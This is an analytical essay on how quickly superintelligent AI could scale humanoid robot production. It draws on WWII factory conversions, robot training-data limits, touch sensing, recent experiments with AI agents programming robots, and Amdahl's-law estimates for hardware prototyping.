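In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated Aircraft in California to see how it built the B-24 heavy bomber. According to the journalist Don Sherman, he concluded that its methods were 35 years behind the car industry's. Overnight in his hotel room, he planned a factory that would make a bomber an hour instead of one a day.

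Workers started clearing woodland at Willow Run, near Detroit, on 28 March 1941, according to History.com's *This Day In History*. The caption to The Henry Ford's photograph *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground* dates the groundbreaking to September 1940, but that was before Sorensen had drawn the plant. The photograph may show the aircraft-engine factory that, as Time reported, Ford started building in Detroit around that time.

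The first bomber came off the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*. Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) dates the first completed bomber to September 1942, about 17 months after the clearing started. Ford's official deliveries also began that month.

The following year went badly. The Army had issued eight design changes while Ford was planning the plant, and more changes delayed or stopped production after it opened. Ford struggled to adapt car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected. In September 1943, two and a half years after work began on the site, Army officials had so little confidence in the plant that they suggested the government take over its management.

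Production did not reach a bomber an hour until the spring of 1944. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports 453 planes in 468 working hours that April, while the official history gives a peak of 428 in August. Ford delivered 6,791 complete B-24s during the war, but only 1,315 before 1944. It also made 1,893 kits for other companies to assemble. Sorensen later claimed that the plant "came through on schedule", which is hard to reconcile with the Army's threat to take it over.

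It took about 19 months to go from the first bomber to one an hour, longer than it had taken to clear the woodland, build the plant and finish the first bomber. A robot factory might similarly produce its first good robot long before it could make thousands a day.

### Chrysler's tank arsenal

Chrysler's tank plant started more smoothly. In 1940 Knudsen asked Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, whether he could build tanks. Keller agreed and proposed a permanent factory near Detroit, according to TACOM (2014), a history from the Army command responsible for tanks. The Army signed the contract on 15 August (WW2DB, *15 Aug 1940*), and Chrysler built the plant on farmland that winter. The plant needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised jigs and fixtures, and the Army replaced the original tank design with a larger one before production started.

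The first tank left the plant on 24 April 1941, just over eight months after the contract. The American Automobile Industry in World War Two's *Detroit Tank Arsenal Photos* lists 3,352 tanks of the first model, the M3, in 1941 and 1942. Chrysler then switched to the M4 and made 896 in December 1942, a wartime record according to WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant file photo*. So the plant took 20 months to go from its first tank to its peak, about as long as Willow Run took to go from its first bomber to one an hour. The first tank probably came so much sooner than the first bomber partly because tanks have more in common with trucks than bombers do.

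The arsenal built 22,234 tanks during the war. The Michigan Department of Natural Resources says this was over a quarter of American production, which implies a total of under 89,000.

### New plants and converted ones

Willow Run and the tank arsenal were new, government-funded plants on undeveloped land, not converted car factories. Alexander's comparison with Willow Run is therefore much stronger evidence about how quickly a car company can build a new factory for an unfamiliar product than about how quickly anyone could convert an old one.

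Converted car plants assembled only a small share of American aircraft by weight. Between 1940 and 1944, twelve large pre-war aircraft plants, all greatly enlarged, produced more than half of the total airframe weight, and new assembly plants produced more than 35%. Ford's 6.2% came from Willow Run, a new plant. The best example of conversion is the Eastern Aircraft division of General Motors, which built Navy planes at sites including a former car assembly plant in Linden, New Jersey. Eastern made 13,449 aircraft, but they were small and made up only 2.4% of the weight.

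Car companies contributed more as suppliers. Subcontractors, nearly all of them from the car industry, produced about 30% of airframe weight. Car companies also built well over half of the aircraft engines, though many of these came from new plants too. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine factories, while Packard converted an empty one. The share of engines from converted factories was therefore smaller, but the official history doesn't give a figure.

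Detroit's managers and engineers were more useful to the aircraft programme than its buildings and machines. This partly supports the fast scenarios, since superintelligence would supply abundant management and engineering. But it also suggests that a converted plant might need a lot of new equipment. The government spent 61% of its money for Army Air Forces plants on machinery and equipment, and 35% on buildings.

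### Waiting for tools or sorting out confusion

Many wartime managers were waiting for machine tools until the end of 1942, and delays like this make a fivefold speed-up less believable. Almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed late tools for its delays at some point between 1940 and 1943. One bomber plant in Omaha had only half its tools in January 1942, when it should have had all of them. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, Knudsen had expected it to take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak production.

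Conversions of car-engine factories were delayed for the same reason. A conversion took about 23 months, as long as building a new aircraft-engine plant, because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up a new building.

By the middle of 1943 the country had more machine tools than it needed, yet aircraft deliveries were usually behind schedule. Charles E. Wilson, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board (not the Wilson who ran General Motors), blamed bad management. The Air Forces blamed shortages of materials, especially aluminium. Production officials replied that the aircraft companies ordered their materials badly and hoarded them. If they were right, bad management caused some of the shortage, and an AI that could see every company's inventory might have solved that part of the problem.

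New assembly plants took an average of 18 months to produce an acceptable aircraft, then another 13 to reach full production. These intervals give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The first stage was mostly building and equipping the plant. If AI only halved that stage but made the second ten times faster, the total would fall from 31 months to about ten, a threefold speed-up. To make the whole process five times faster, AI would have to cut the first stage to less than five months, which is less time than it took just to build Tesla's Shanghai plant.

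### Learning and productivity

Factories needed much less labour per unit as they gained experience making a product. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for each B-17 bomber in January 1943, and 18,600 a year later. Over the same year, the labour needed for a P-47 fighter fell from 22,200 hours to 9,100. Across the aircraft industry, airframe weight produced per worker more than quadrupled between January 1941 and May 1944, even though the new workers were less skilled.

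The economist Alexander Field disputes the view, common among historians, that such gains show the war made American manufacturing more productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that the sector's total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital it used) fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or about 19% in total. Productivity is hard to measure in wartime because companies make such different products than in peacetime, but Field finds a decline of 1.4% a year even from 1941 to 1948, by which time the country was at peace.

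A review on the history website Bunk quotes Field's explanation that historians concentrated on the factories' eventual recovery and ignored their losses from switching to unfamiliar products and from standing idle while materials were scarce or other companies hoarded them. Field also argued in an earlier paper, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), that wartime mass production had little relevance after 1945 because nobody wanted the same mix of products again.

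Productivity can fall across a whole sector even while individual plants learn fast. Workers get better at a product as they keep making it, but they lose much of the benefit of that experience when the product changes. Thousands of factories changed products at about the same time. AI could reduce this loss by telling each worker what to do, but idle time in factories waiting for parts would be harder to avoid.

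The hours of labour per plane matter more for the robot lag than the fall in productivity, because governments in an arms race might accept an inefficient economy if it gave them robots quickly. The wartime record suggests that a converted plant would be least efficient in its first year, and in AI 2027 production has to reach a million robots a month within that year.

### Five times faster

The table divides the wartime intervals by five, the speed-up assumed in AI 2027. The averages come from the official history.

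| Interval | Actual months | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant, to first acceptable aircraft | 18 | 3.6 |
| The same, to full production | 31 | 6.2 |
| Expansion of a working plant, to its new target | 21 | 4.2 |
| Switch from one type of aircraft to another, to full production | 28 | 5.6 |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines, to full production | about 23 | 4.6 |
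| Willow Run, from clearing the site to first bomber | about 17 | 3.4 |
| The same, to a bomber an hour | about 37 | 7.4 |
| Tank arsenal, from contract to first tank | 8 | 1.6 |
| The same, to peak production | 28 | 5.6 |

At five times the wartime speed, most of the intervals to full production would be between four and a half and seven and a half months. AI 2027's race ending allows roughly half a year for the factory work, which is consistent with its own assumption. In the slowdown ending, about four months pass between the announcement of the zones and the projected output of a million robots a month. That is slightly less than it would take even to expand a working plant at that speed.

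These intervals are for single plants, but the scenario requires a whole industry. American aircraft production peaked 46 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, and a fifth of that is about nine months. That would still fit within the 12 months between superintelligence and production of a million robots a month in the race ending.

The wartime record offers little direct support for the factor of five. Combat planes designed before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years to get from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, leaving out the B-17, which had unusual delays. Later ones took about three years. By this measure, war and almost unlimited money made the process about 1.4 times faster, although the later group included the B-29, a far more complex aircraft. To reach a factor of five, superintelligence would have to provide a much bigger speed-up than the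 war did.

### How robots differ from bombers

American factories mostly made weapons that engineers had already designed, whereas nobody has yet built a humanoid that can do most physical jobs. Some of the wartime designs were barely finished, which narrows the difference. Consolidated had completed only seven B-24s by December 1940, according to the writer Samantha Quigley, and a month later Ford was planning to mass-produce the plane. But the B-24 could already fly, and Ford still lost months to design changes. For a robot without a proven design, the time from design to the 500th aircraft is a better guide than the time needed to convert a plant. At five times the wartime speed, reaching the 500th robot would take about seven months, and output would still be far below a million a month.

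The military coped with design changes by letting factories build a standard plane, which was then altered at separate modification centres. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Robot makers could fix software faults with an update, but would need something like these centres if a hand or knee turned out to be badly designed.

Measuring the conversion from 1942 also makes it look faster than it was. The car industry finished most of the conversion within five months of the ban on car production, but it already had $4 billion of munitions orders at the time of Pearl Harbor, and many new plants were under construction. AI companies could likewise order tools and parts before they had superintelligence, but in AI 2027 the serious factory work starts much later.

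Labour was plentiful in the 1940s, and it would probably be plentiful in the scenarios too. The aircraft workforce grew from about 100,000 in January 1940 to 2.1 million at the end of 1943. But companies were short of skilled workers and managers, and turnover was so high that in 1942 they had to hire 2,100 people to gain 1,000. If AI could teach beginners and run the factories, it would relieve the worst of these shortages.

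The government bought almost everything, which guaranteed demand and encouraged companies to build complete planes at the expense of spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts to keep the others flying. A target of a million robots a month could cause the same problem, leaving many robots idle because they need a new actuator.

### Why robots might be faster

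In other ways, the wartime record may underestimate what is possible. Much of the delay before 1942 came from arguments about contracts, taxes and competition, and a government that feared losing an arms race to another country's AI might settle these in weeks. Even in 1942, the factories weren't fully used. That May, some of the biggest aircraft companies were running plants only five days a week. In December, new plants in four cities were operating at 20% of capacity or less because they were still starting up.

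Modern factories also have many machines that engineers can reprogram to make a new part. In 1942, engineers often had to design and build a special machine for a new part, which is why converting an engine factory took so long. Reprogramming would help most with housings and gears, and less with parts that need their own moulds or dies.

Robots are also much smaller than bombers, so building them takes less space and lighter equipment. But at a million robots a month, a year's output would weigh almost twice as much as all the airframes and spares that the United States made in 1944. On the other hand, AI would start with a much larger car industry than Knudsen had.

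General Motors carried out a small conversion quickly in 2020. That March, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it partnered with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker. About a month later they were producing ventilators at a General Motors parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and by the start of September they had completed a government order for 30,000. But Ventec already had a proven design, and workers could assemble the ventilators without the heavy presses and special tools that an aircraft plant needed.

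## Would superhuman AI researchers solve robot control?

Even if a converted car plant could make a million robots a month, they would be useless if nobody had worked out how to control them. Aschenbrenner regards control as mostly a machine-learning problem, which superhuman AI researchers would be very good at. Whether they could solve it within months depends on whether robotics lacks ideas or data. Millions of AI researchers could supply ideas, but collecting data from real robots and sensors would take longer.

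### How developers train robots now

A company that wants a robot to fold T-shirts usually starts with *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. Cameras film each fold while the robot records the position of every joint. After hundreds of folds, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds, the company uses *imitation learning*, training a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the images and joint positions.

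Folding T-shirts suits the method well. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by his colleague Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, points out that a robot can do it by opening and closing its hands, that a camera can see whether the grasp is good, and that a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. The recordings contain no force or touch data, because operators get almost no sense of either from the robot. Holson's harder test is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. A robot trained this way would probably fail at the button, which is smaller than its usual error and hidden behind its fingers.

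A robot may also fail with clothes it hasn't seen. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several policies on four real tasks, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag. ACT, an imitation policy, succeeded 48% of the time with familiar objects and 5% with new ones. π0, a policy first trained on many other tasks, fell only from about 72% to 58%.

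π0 is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers build a VLA by taking a model that already understands images and text and training it to output robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. It looks through up to four cameras, reads an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and plans 50 small movements, which on most of its robots is one second of action. It carries out a third or half of a second's worth and then plans again.

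Physical Intelligence has also used reinforcement learning (trial and error) to train specialist policies for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the specialists' attempts. It matched all of them and was faster at folding laundry and building boxes.

Practising in simulation is much cheaper, and the skills learned there transfer well to real robots for walking, flying and even backflips, but badly for handling objects. Handling is hard to simulate because friction depends on microscopic details of a surface, materials bend slightly, and the contact between a finger and an object keeps changing. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

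### Reasons to expect a quick solution

One reason for optimism is that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. A 20-year-old can fold laundry, drive and assemble furniture, despite having spent most of their life on other things. Evolution gave the brain a head start, but pre-training gives models one too. Better algorithms could therefore probably learn much more from each hour of data.

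A clever idea can make more of the data useful for training. Developers used to throw away clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts, because a policy that imitates them gets worse. Ai and colleagues kept them, labelled each with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from one to five, and then instructed the finished policy to work fast, at quality five and without mistakes. When they left out the labels, performance dropped on every task they checked. AI researchers could test thousands of ideas like this on existing recordings.

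Better simulators might replace much of the remaining data. A simulated robot can practise far faster than a real one, and writing simulators is cognitive work.

The teleoperation argument is that if people can do a job through a robot by remote control, as they did housework with the students' $30,000 robot, the robot's body is good enough and only the software for that job is missing. Ai and colleagues provide a better example, because they directly compared a policy, π0.7, with human operators. Using two heavy industrial arms that had never done any laundry, π0.7 folded a shirt as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with the same arms.

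The operators also felt almost nothing through the controls, so a good enough policy wouldn't need a sense of touch to do anything they could do. But this argument applies only to jobs that operators can manage, and it doesn't show how long the arms would last.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In his August 2025 Science Robotics editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest comparable set of robot data held about one year of recordings, and collecting it had taken a little under a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

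He means this as an illustration of the problem, not a forecast, and it assumes that neither the rate of collection nor the efficiency of learning will change. If *n* robots record around the clock and learning becomes *e* times more efficient, the wait in years is:

100,000 ÷ (*n* × *e*)

| Efficiency of learning | Data needed | Wait with 1 robot | With 1,000 robots | With 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
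| As today | 100,000 years | 100,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| 10 times better | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 times better | 100 years | 100 years | 5 weeks | 4 days |

A tenfold improvement would still leave 10,000 years of data to collect, which would be a big industrial project. Someone teleoperating robots full time records about 2,000 hours a year, so the work would keep 44,000 people busy for a year. With a thousandfold improvement, 440 people could collect the data in a year.

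Both figures in Goldberg's comparison are rough. Robots may need less than 100,000 years of data, because a VLA starts with a model that has already learned from the internet what a kitchen is and what a kettle is for. They may need more if the recordings are repetitive, because hours of data are a poor measure when most of the hours look alike. For example, package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years, well over ten times as much as the dataset in his comparison. Those machines can sort and stack packages, but they can't make a bed.

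### What more data has achieved so far

Experiments on data and performance offer another check on the arithmetic. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot policy's average score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.47 after training on 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. Ten times as much data therefore cut the gap between the score and the maximum by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42.

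If that trend continued, halving the shortfall would take about 1,000 times more data. Making learning 10 times more efficient would have the same effect as 10 times more data, raising the score from 0.58 to 0.67. A 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would raise it to 0.79, which is too low for a factory. By this measure, even the hopeful case in the table might not produce a reliable robot. But the trend comes from only three data points and one kind of policy, and a better algorithm might steepen the curve as well as shift it.

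Later experiments have found steady gains too. In *EgoScale* (2026), the policy's prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of first-person video of people's hands doubled, and real robots became more dexterous as it fell. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with human video added:

error ≈ 0.03205 − 0.00302 × ln(hours)

This formula can't hold for long, because the error would reach zero at about 41,000 hours (less than five years) of data. It therefore can't be used to estimate what 100,000 years of data would achieve.

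*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on unfamiliar tasks without any extra training. One robot's success rate increased from 13% to 31% as the dataset grew through four sizes, and was still rising at 30,000 hours. The robot could sometimes flip objects after only 1.2 hours of its own data on that skill, so it must have learned a good deal from other robots' recordings. But 31% is far from useful, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computing power.

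All of these results concern how well a policy generalises to new objects and places. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as a separate problem and notes that a robot can generalise well while its data still limits its physical skill. Factories need both generalisation and precision, and precision matters more for the jobs that would help to build other robots.

### Where the missing data could come from

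YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. Goldberg doubts that robots can learn precise movements from it, because nobody can accurately recover the three-dimensional motion of fingers from a flat picture. *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* suggest that human video is more useful than he expected, at least when a camera on the person's head films the hands up close.

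This matters for the fast scenarios because AI-directed human labour would produce that kind of video. If half a million workers wore camera glasses for 2,000 hours a year, they would record about 114,000 years of physical work in one year. Tesla is already doing this on a small scale, with workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do everyday tasks. The recordings would still lack robot commands and touch, and a human hand is better than any robot hand at the jobs they show. Even so, the Goldberg gap looks much easier to close if AI directs millions of people than it did in 2025.

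Goldberg recommends getting robots into paid work as soon as possible, so that they collect data while they earn money. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test piece by piece. He accepts that learning from data will win eventually. He has a commercial interest in combining the two, because Ambi depends on it, but roboticists more widely disagree about which approach to use. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out a heated debate over the two approaches.

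Goldberg's alternative to collecting more data is traditional engineering, and the main objection to it is that it takes so much skilled work. Superhuman AI researchers would weaken that objection, because a million AI engineers could perhaps write and debug special code for every job in an economy, which a human team can't do.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

In a September 2025 essay, Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several families of industrial robots, argues that the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. By then, Tesla and Figure had both announced that they would train their humanoids largely on video of people.

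He argues that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language because engineers first converted the data into a form that keeps what matters, even though these systems seem to learn everything from raw data. For speech, engineers could use telephone companies' methods for compressing a voice while keeping it intelligible. Cameras and writing already did the same for pictures and language. Nobody has developed a comparable way to capture touch, store it or play it back to someone else, so there is no touch data to train on.

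Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors in their hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

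Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called humanoids a "few-years-away problem" in March of the same year. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia supplies chips to robot makers, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to persuade investors not to wait for humanoids.

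The match experiment is only limited evidence against the fast scenarios, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a worker but ran all day and night would do three-quarters as much work as someone on an eight-hour shift. But the woman could still feel the rest of her fingers and the force in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

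Robots can also get some sense of touch from their motors, since a motor draws more current when something resists it. In experiments on pins and computer parts, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) found that these signals were crucial for detecting when an object slipped and for controlling the grip. This supports Brooks's view that force matters, but also shows that existing hardware can measure some of it. π0.7 senses even less, taking in camera images and joint positions, yet it can peel a cucumber and operate an espresso machine with simple two-fingered grippers.

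None of this refutes Brooks's narrower claim that nobody has made a human-like hand with human-like dexterity. If most factory jobs need such a hand, better algorithms won't be enough. But part of his essay concerns algorithms. He thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a standard policy just converts the latest sensor readings into the next movement. AI researchers could work on policies that plan and adjust in this way without waiting for new sensors.

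### Performance in unfamiliar homes

The most impressive demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 took place in homes. For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested its robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. The robots followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects and cleaning up spills, much more successfully than the company's earlier models.

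π0.7 could also do a few jobs that were missing from its training data. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time, and the researchers could then use the spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy that gave them automatically. A superhuman AI could do this coaching for every robot at once, which would let it use its general knowledge without learning to control each motor.

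But a few rooms is a small sample, and the company ran the tests itself. Needing two attempts to pick something up also matters less in a home than in a factory.

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on difficult tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but they allow up to eight tries. A policy that succeeded on only 44% of independent tries would also reach 99% within eight. Their policy's tries were not independent, because it could see what had gone wrong, and learning to recover is an achievement. Extra tries would still slow down an assembly line, and some mistakes would break the part.

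Ambi's package-sorting machines give an idea of how reliable robots are in everyday commercial use. Sorting packages is a much narrower job than housework, yet after more than 100 million packages the machines still drop one a few times an hour and need a person to help. That is good enough for a warehouse with staff, but a plant with no people in it would need robots that can also fix each other's mistakes.

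### AI systems that program robots

AI systems have been doing small parts of robotics research for several years. Xiao and colleagues describe a system called Eureka, in which a language model wrote the scoring rule for reinforcement learning, then revised it based on the training results. Eureka could do this quickly because its simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent edited the training code and ran the experiments for a simulated four-legged robot.

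Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether AI could help beginners work with a real robot. Eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience spent a day in August 2025 programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The four who could use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, while the other four finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got its robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

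In the follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the robot dog without the employees. A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved commands. Opus 4.7 did four of the tasks in under ten minutes, compared with three hours for the earlier team with Claude and six hours for the team without it.

The four tasks were mostly ordinary programming, so the 19-fold or 38-fold speed-up is mostly a speed-up of programming rather than of robotics. Opus 4.7 could position the dog behind the ball and knock it, but it couldn't guide the ball home, because that requires watching where the ball goes and correcting the next push. People did this easily with a hand controller after some practice. The dog also walked using the manufacturer's software, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could develop low-level control. Ilie and colleagues think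 current models could manage the fetching with more time and better tools, as one experienced researcher did.

### Practice on real robots

Xiao and colleagues went further by letting AI agents run whole research projects on up to eight robot stations. People first helped set up each task, which included recording a few minutes of successes and failures. The agents then wrote code to detect success and to put the objects back after each attempt. After that, they read papers, changed the training methods and tested the results by themselves.

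In one task, Push-T, a robot has to slide a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three AI agents solved it in simulation within a few hours. Two then failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. Goldberg co-wrote the paper, and the result fits his warning about simulation.

Adding robots sped up the work, but less than proportionally. Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each cut the time to solve the real Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time to insert a pin into a hole from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's results, so each robot was idle for longer, and the total amount of AI computation rose faster than the time fell. If the formula for irreducible physical time applies here, a 2.5-fold speedup from eight times the resources means that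 about 31% of the work couldn't be shared out, and that adding more robots could make the work at most about 3.2 times faster than with one. Better-organised agents might reduce that share.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran a larger test in *SEAR* (October 2026), giving five language models 330 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 and two models that had not done the simulated tasks worked on five real tasks with a two-armed robot. They practised each task for up to 12 hours and had to reset the objects themselves. An operator then set up ten new scenes per task.

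| Model | Score when its finished program ran alone | Score when the model controlled the robot live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | not tested |

GPT-6 Astra did much better live because it could look at a new image, notice a mistake and correct it. But live attempts were slower, typically taking 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a program. The live scores come from only five scenes per task and one practice run per model.

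Opus 5's practice was a poor guide to the test. It chose the hard version of Push-T, in which the robot has to turn the block by more than 90 degrees, for only 10 of its 64 practice attempts, but six of the ten test scenes were of this kind. It scored 40% on the test. Superhuman researchers would probably notice such a gap, but they would still need robots to practise the difficult cases.

Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial failures of the finished programs and models on the real robot. None of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases (75%), the robot stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the AI had chosen, often after one bad experience during practice. For example, Fable 5.1 had set the arm's maximum reach at 49 centimetres, although it could reach 56 with the gripper tilted. These are reasoning errors, and a smarter AI should make far fewer of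 them.

In the simulated tasks, stronger language models also produced better robots, and the differences grew as the tasks got harder. This supports the view that general intelligence carries over to robot control.

### Programs or trained policies?

The experiments by Wang and colleagues also test Goldberg's advice about engineering. Most of their AI agents wrote ordinary programs that find an object in a picture, calculate its position and move the arm there. In another set of runs, Opus 5 trained a VLA on successful attempts by such programs.

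On the hardest group of simulated tasks, the programs succeeded 68% of the time and the VLA 47%. The VLA succeeded 94% of the time on tasks with at least 300 successful demonstrations, but only 21% on those with fewer than 50. Some of that difference is probably due to difficulty, because harder tasks yield fewer successful demonstrations.

When Wang and colleagues moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while the VLA still succeeded 69% of the time. The programs failed because they still calculated every position from the camera's old location. An AI engineer could add a check for this fault in minutes, but it would have to think of every such fault in advance or wait for robots to run into them.

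One of the fastest results came from a different robot, a hand with 22 joints. Within two and a half hours, Fable 5.1 taught it to type on a number pad at more than five keys a second. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of pi three times, with one mistake in total. All the training was on the real hand, and an accurate simulation of it later proved hard to build. Typing needs speed and aim but not much control of force, so the result is little evidence about handling buttons or matches. Still, it shows that some skills take hours rather than years of physical practice.

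### What extra researchers could and couldn't speed up

Superhuman AI researchers would probably make rapid progress on any work that needs only a computer and existing recordings. They could design algorithms that learn from less data, write control programs, coach robots through new jobs and correct the bad reasoning behind most of the failures that Wang and colleagues saw. They could also write simulators, but they would need physical measurements to find out how a rubber seal or a bundle of cables behaves.

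Proving that a robot is reliable also takes physical attempts, however good the policy is. To be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one a minute, this takes a single robot three weeks, or 1,000 robots half an hour. Checking 1,000 different jobs would take those 1,000 robots three weeks if the policy passed every test the first time. A company with a few dozen robots would need more than a year for the same checks.

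The same is true of training data. If superhuman researchers made learning 100 times more efficient, the Goldberg gap would shrink to 1,000 years of data, which 10,000 robots could collect in about five weeks. AI 2027's race ending allows 12 months between superintelligence and a million robots a month, so five weeks would fit. With only 100 robots, collection would take ten years, unless video from human workers could replace most of the robot data. The number of capable robots already in use when the AI arrives may therefore matter as much as the AI's skill.

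Touch is the part of robot control most likely to cause delays. AIs could design a better sensor quickly, but someone would have to make it, fit it to thousands of robot hands and collect touch data nearly from scratch, since almost none of the existing robot data includes it. If the first useful factory jobs can be done with sight and motor force, as many household tasks can, control could plausibly be good enough within a year of superintelligence. If they need a humanlike sense of touch in the fingertips, a delay of several years is more likely, though probably less than Brooks's ten years, since he was assuming human researchers.

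## Can better engineering shorten physical prototyping and testing?

A new touch sensor, hand or knee must go through a hardware development programme before a factory can mass-produce it. Superhuman AI researchers could do the thinking for this very quickly, but somebody would still have to build the parts, run them until they broke and make the production tooling.

### From design to volume production

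Engineers design the robot on a computer and simulate its loads, heat and movements. Then they build prototypes, which usually reveal something the simulation missed, such as a cable that rubs when the elbow bends. They redesign the part and build another round. In life testing, the robots repeat the same movements for weeks or months until something wears out. Toolmakers cut the moulds and dies for volume production, and workers on a pilot line use them to make a first batch and find faults in the production process. Safety engineers also have to certify that the robot is unlikely to injure anyone.

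The durations in this example are invented, and each step starts only when the previous one ends.

| Step | Thinking | Building and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 4 months | none |
| First prototypes | 1 month | 3 months |
| Redesign and second prototypes | 2 months | 2 months |
| Life testing | none | 3 months |
| Tooling | 1 month | 3 months |
| Pilot line | 1 month | 3 months |
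| Safety certification | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 10 months | 15 months |

Let *p* again be the share of irreducible physical time. If everything else goes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, thinking takes 40% of the time and physical work takes 60%, so even instant thinking would make the programme only 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times faster. As with the wartime conversion, a fivefold speed-up would require the physical share, *p*, to be at most 20%. With *p* at 20%, making the thinking ten times faster would make the programme only 3.6 times faster.

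### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the physical work as fixed, but better engineers can also change what physical work a project needs. They can get a part right in fewer attempts, do several steps at once, or choose a design that is quick to build. Each row below adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 1 |
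| Thinking takes no time | 15 months | 1.7 |
| One round of prototypes is enough | 13 months | 1.9 |
| Tooling overlaps with life testing, and certification with the pilot line | 9 months | 2.8 |
| Prototypes take one month, and tooling, life testing and the pilot line two months each | 5 months | 5 |

A fivefold speed-up is therefore possible even though physical work takes 60% of the original time, but it requires every one of these changes, and they carry risks. For example, if a life test shows that a gear has to be larger, the company may have to scrap the tools it has already cut.

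Building several prototypes at once also helps less than one might expect, much as extra robot stations did in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues. Engineers can compare several designs in the same month, but they can't test an improvement to a part until they know what was wrong with it.

### How car companies halved their development times

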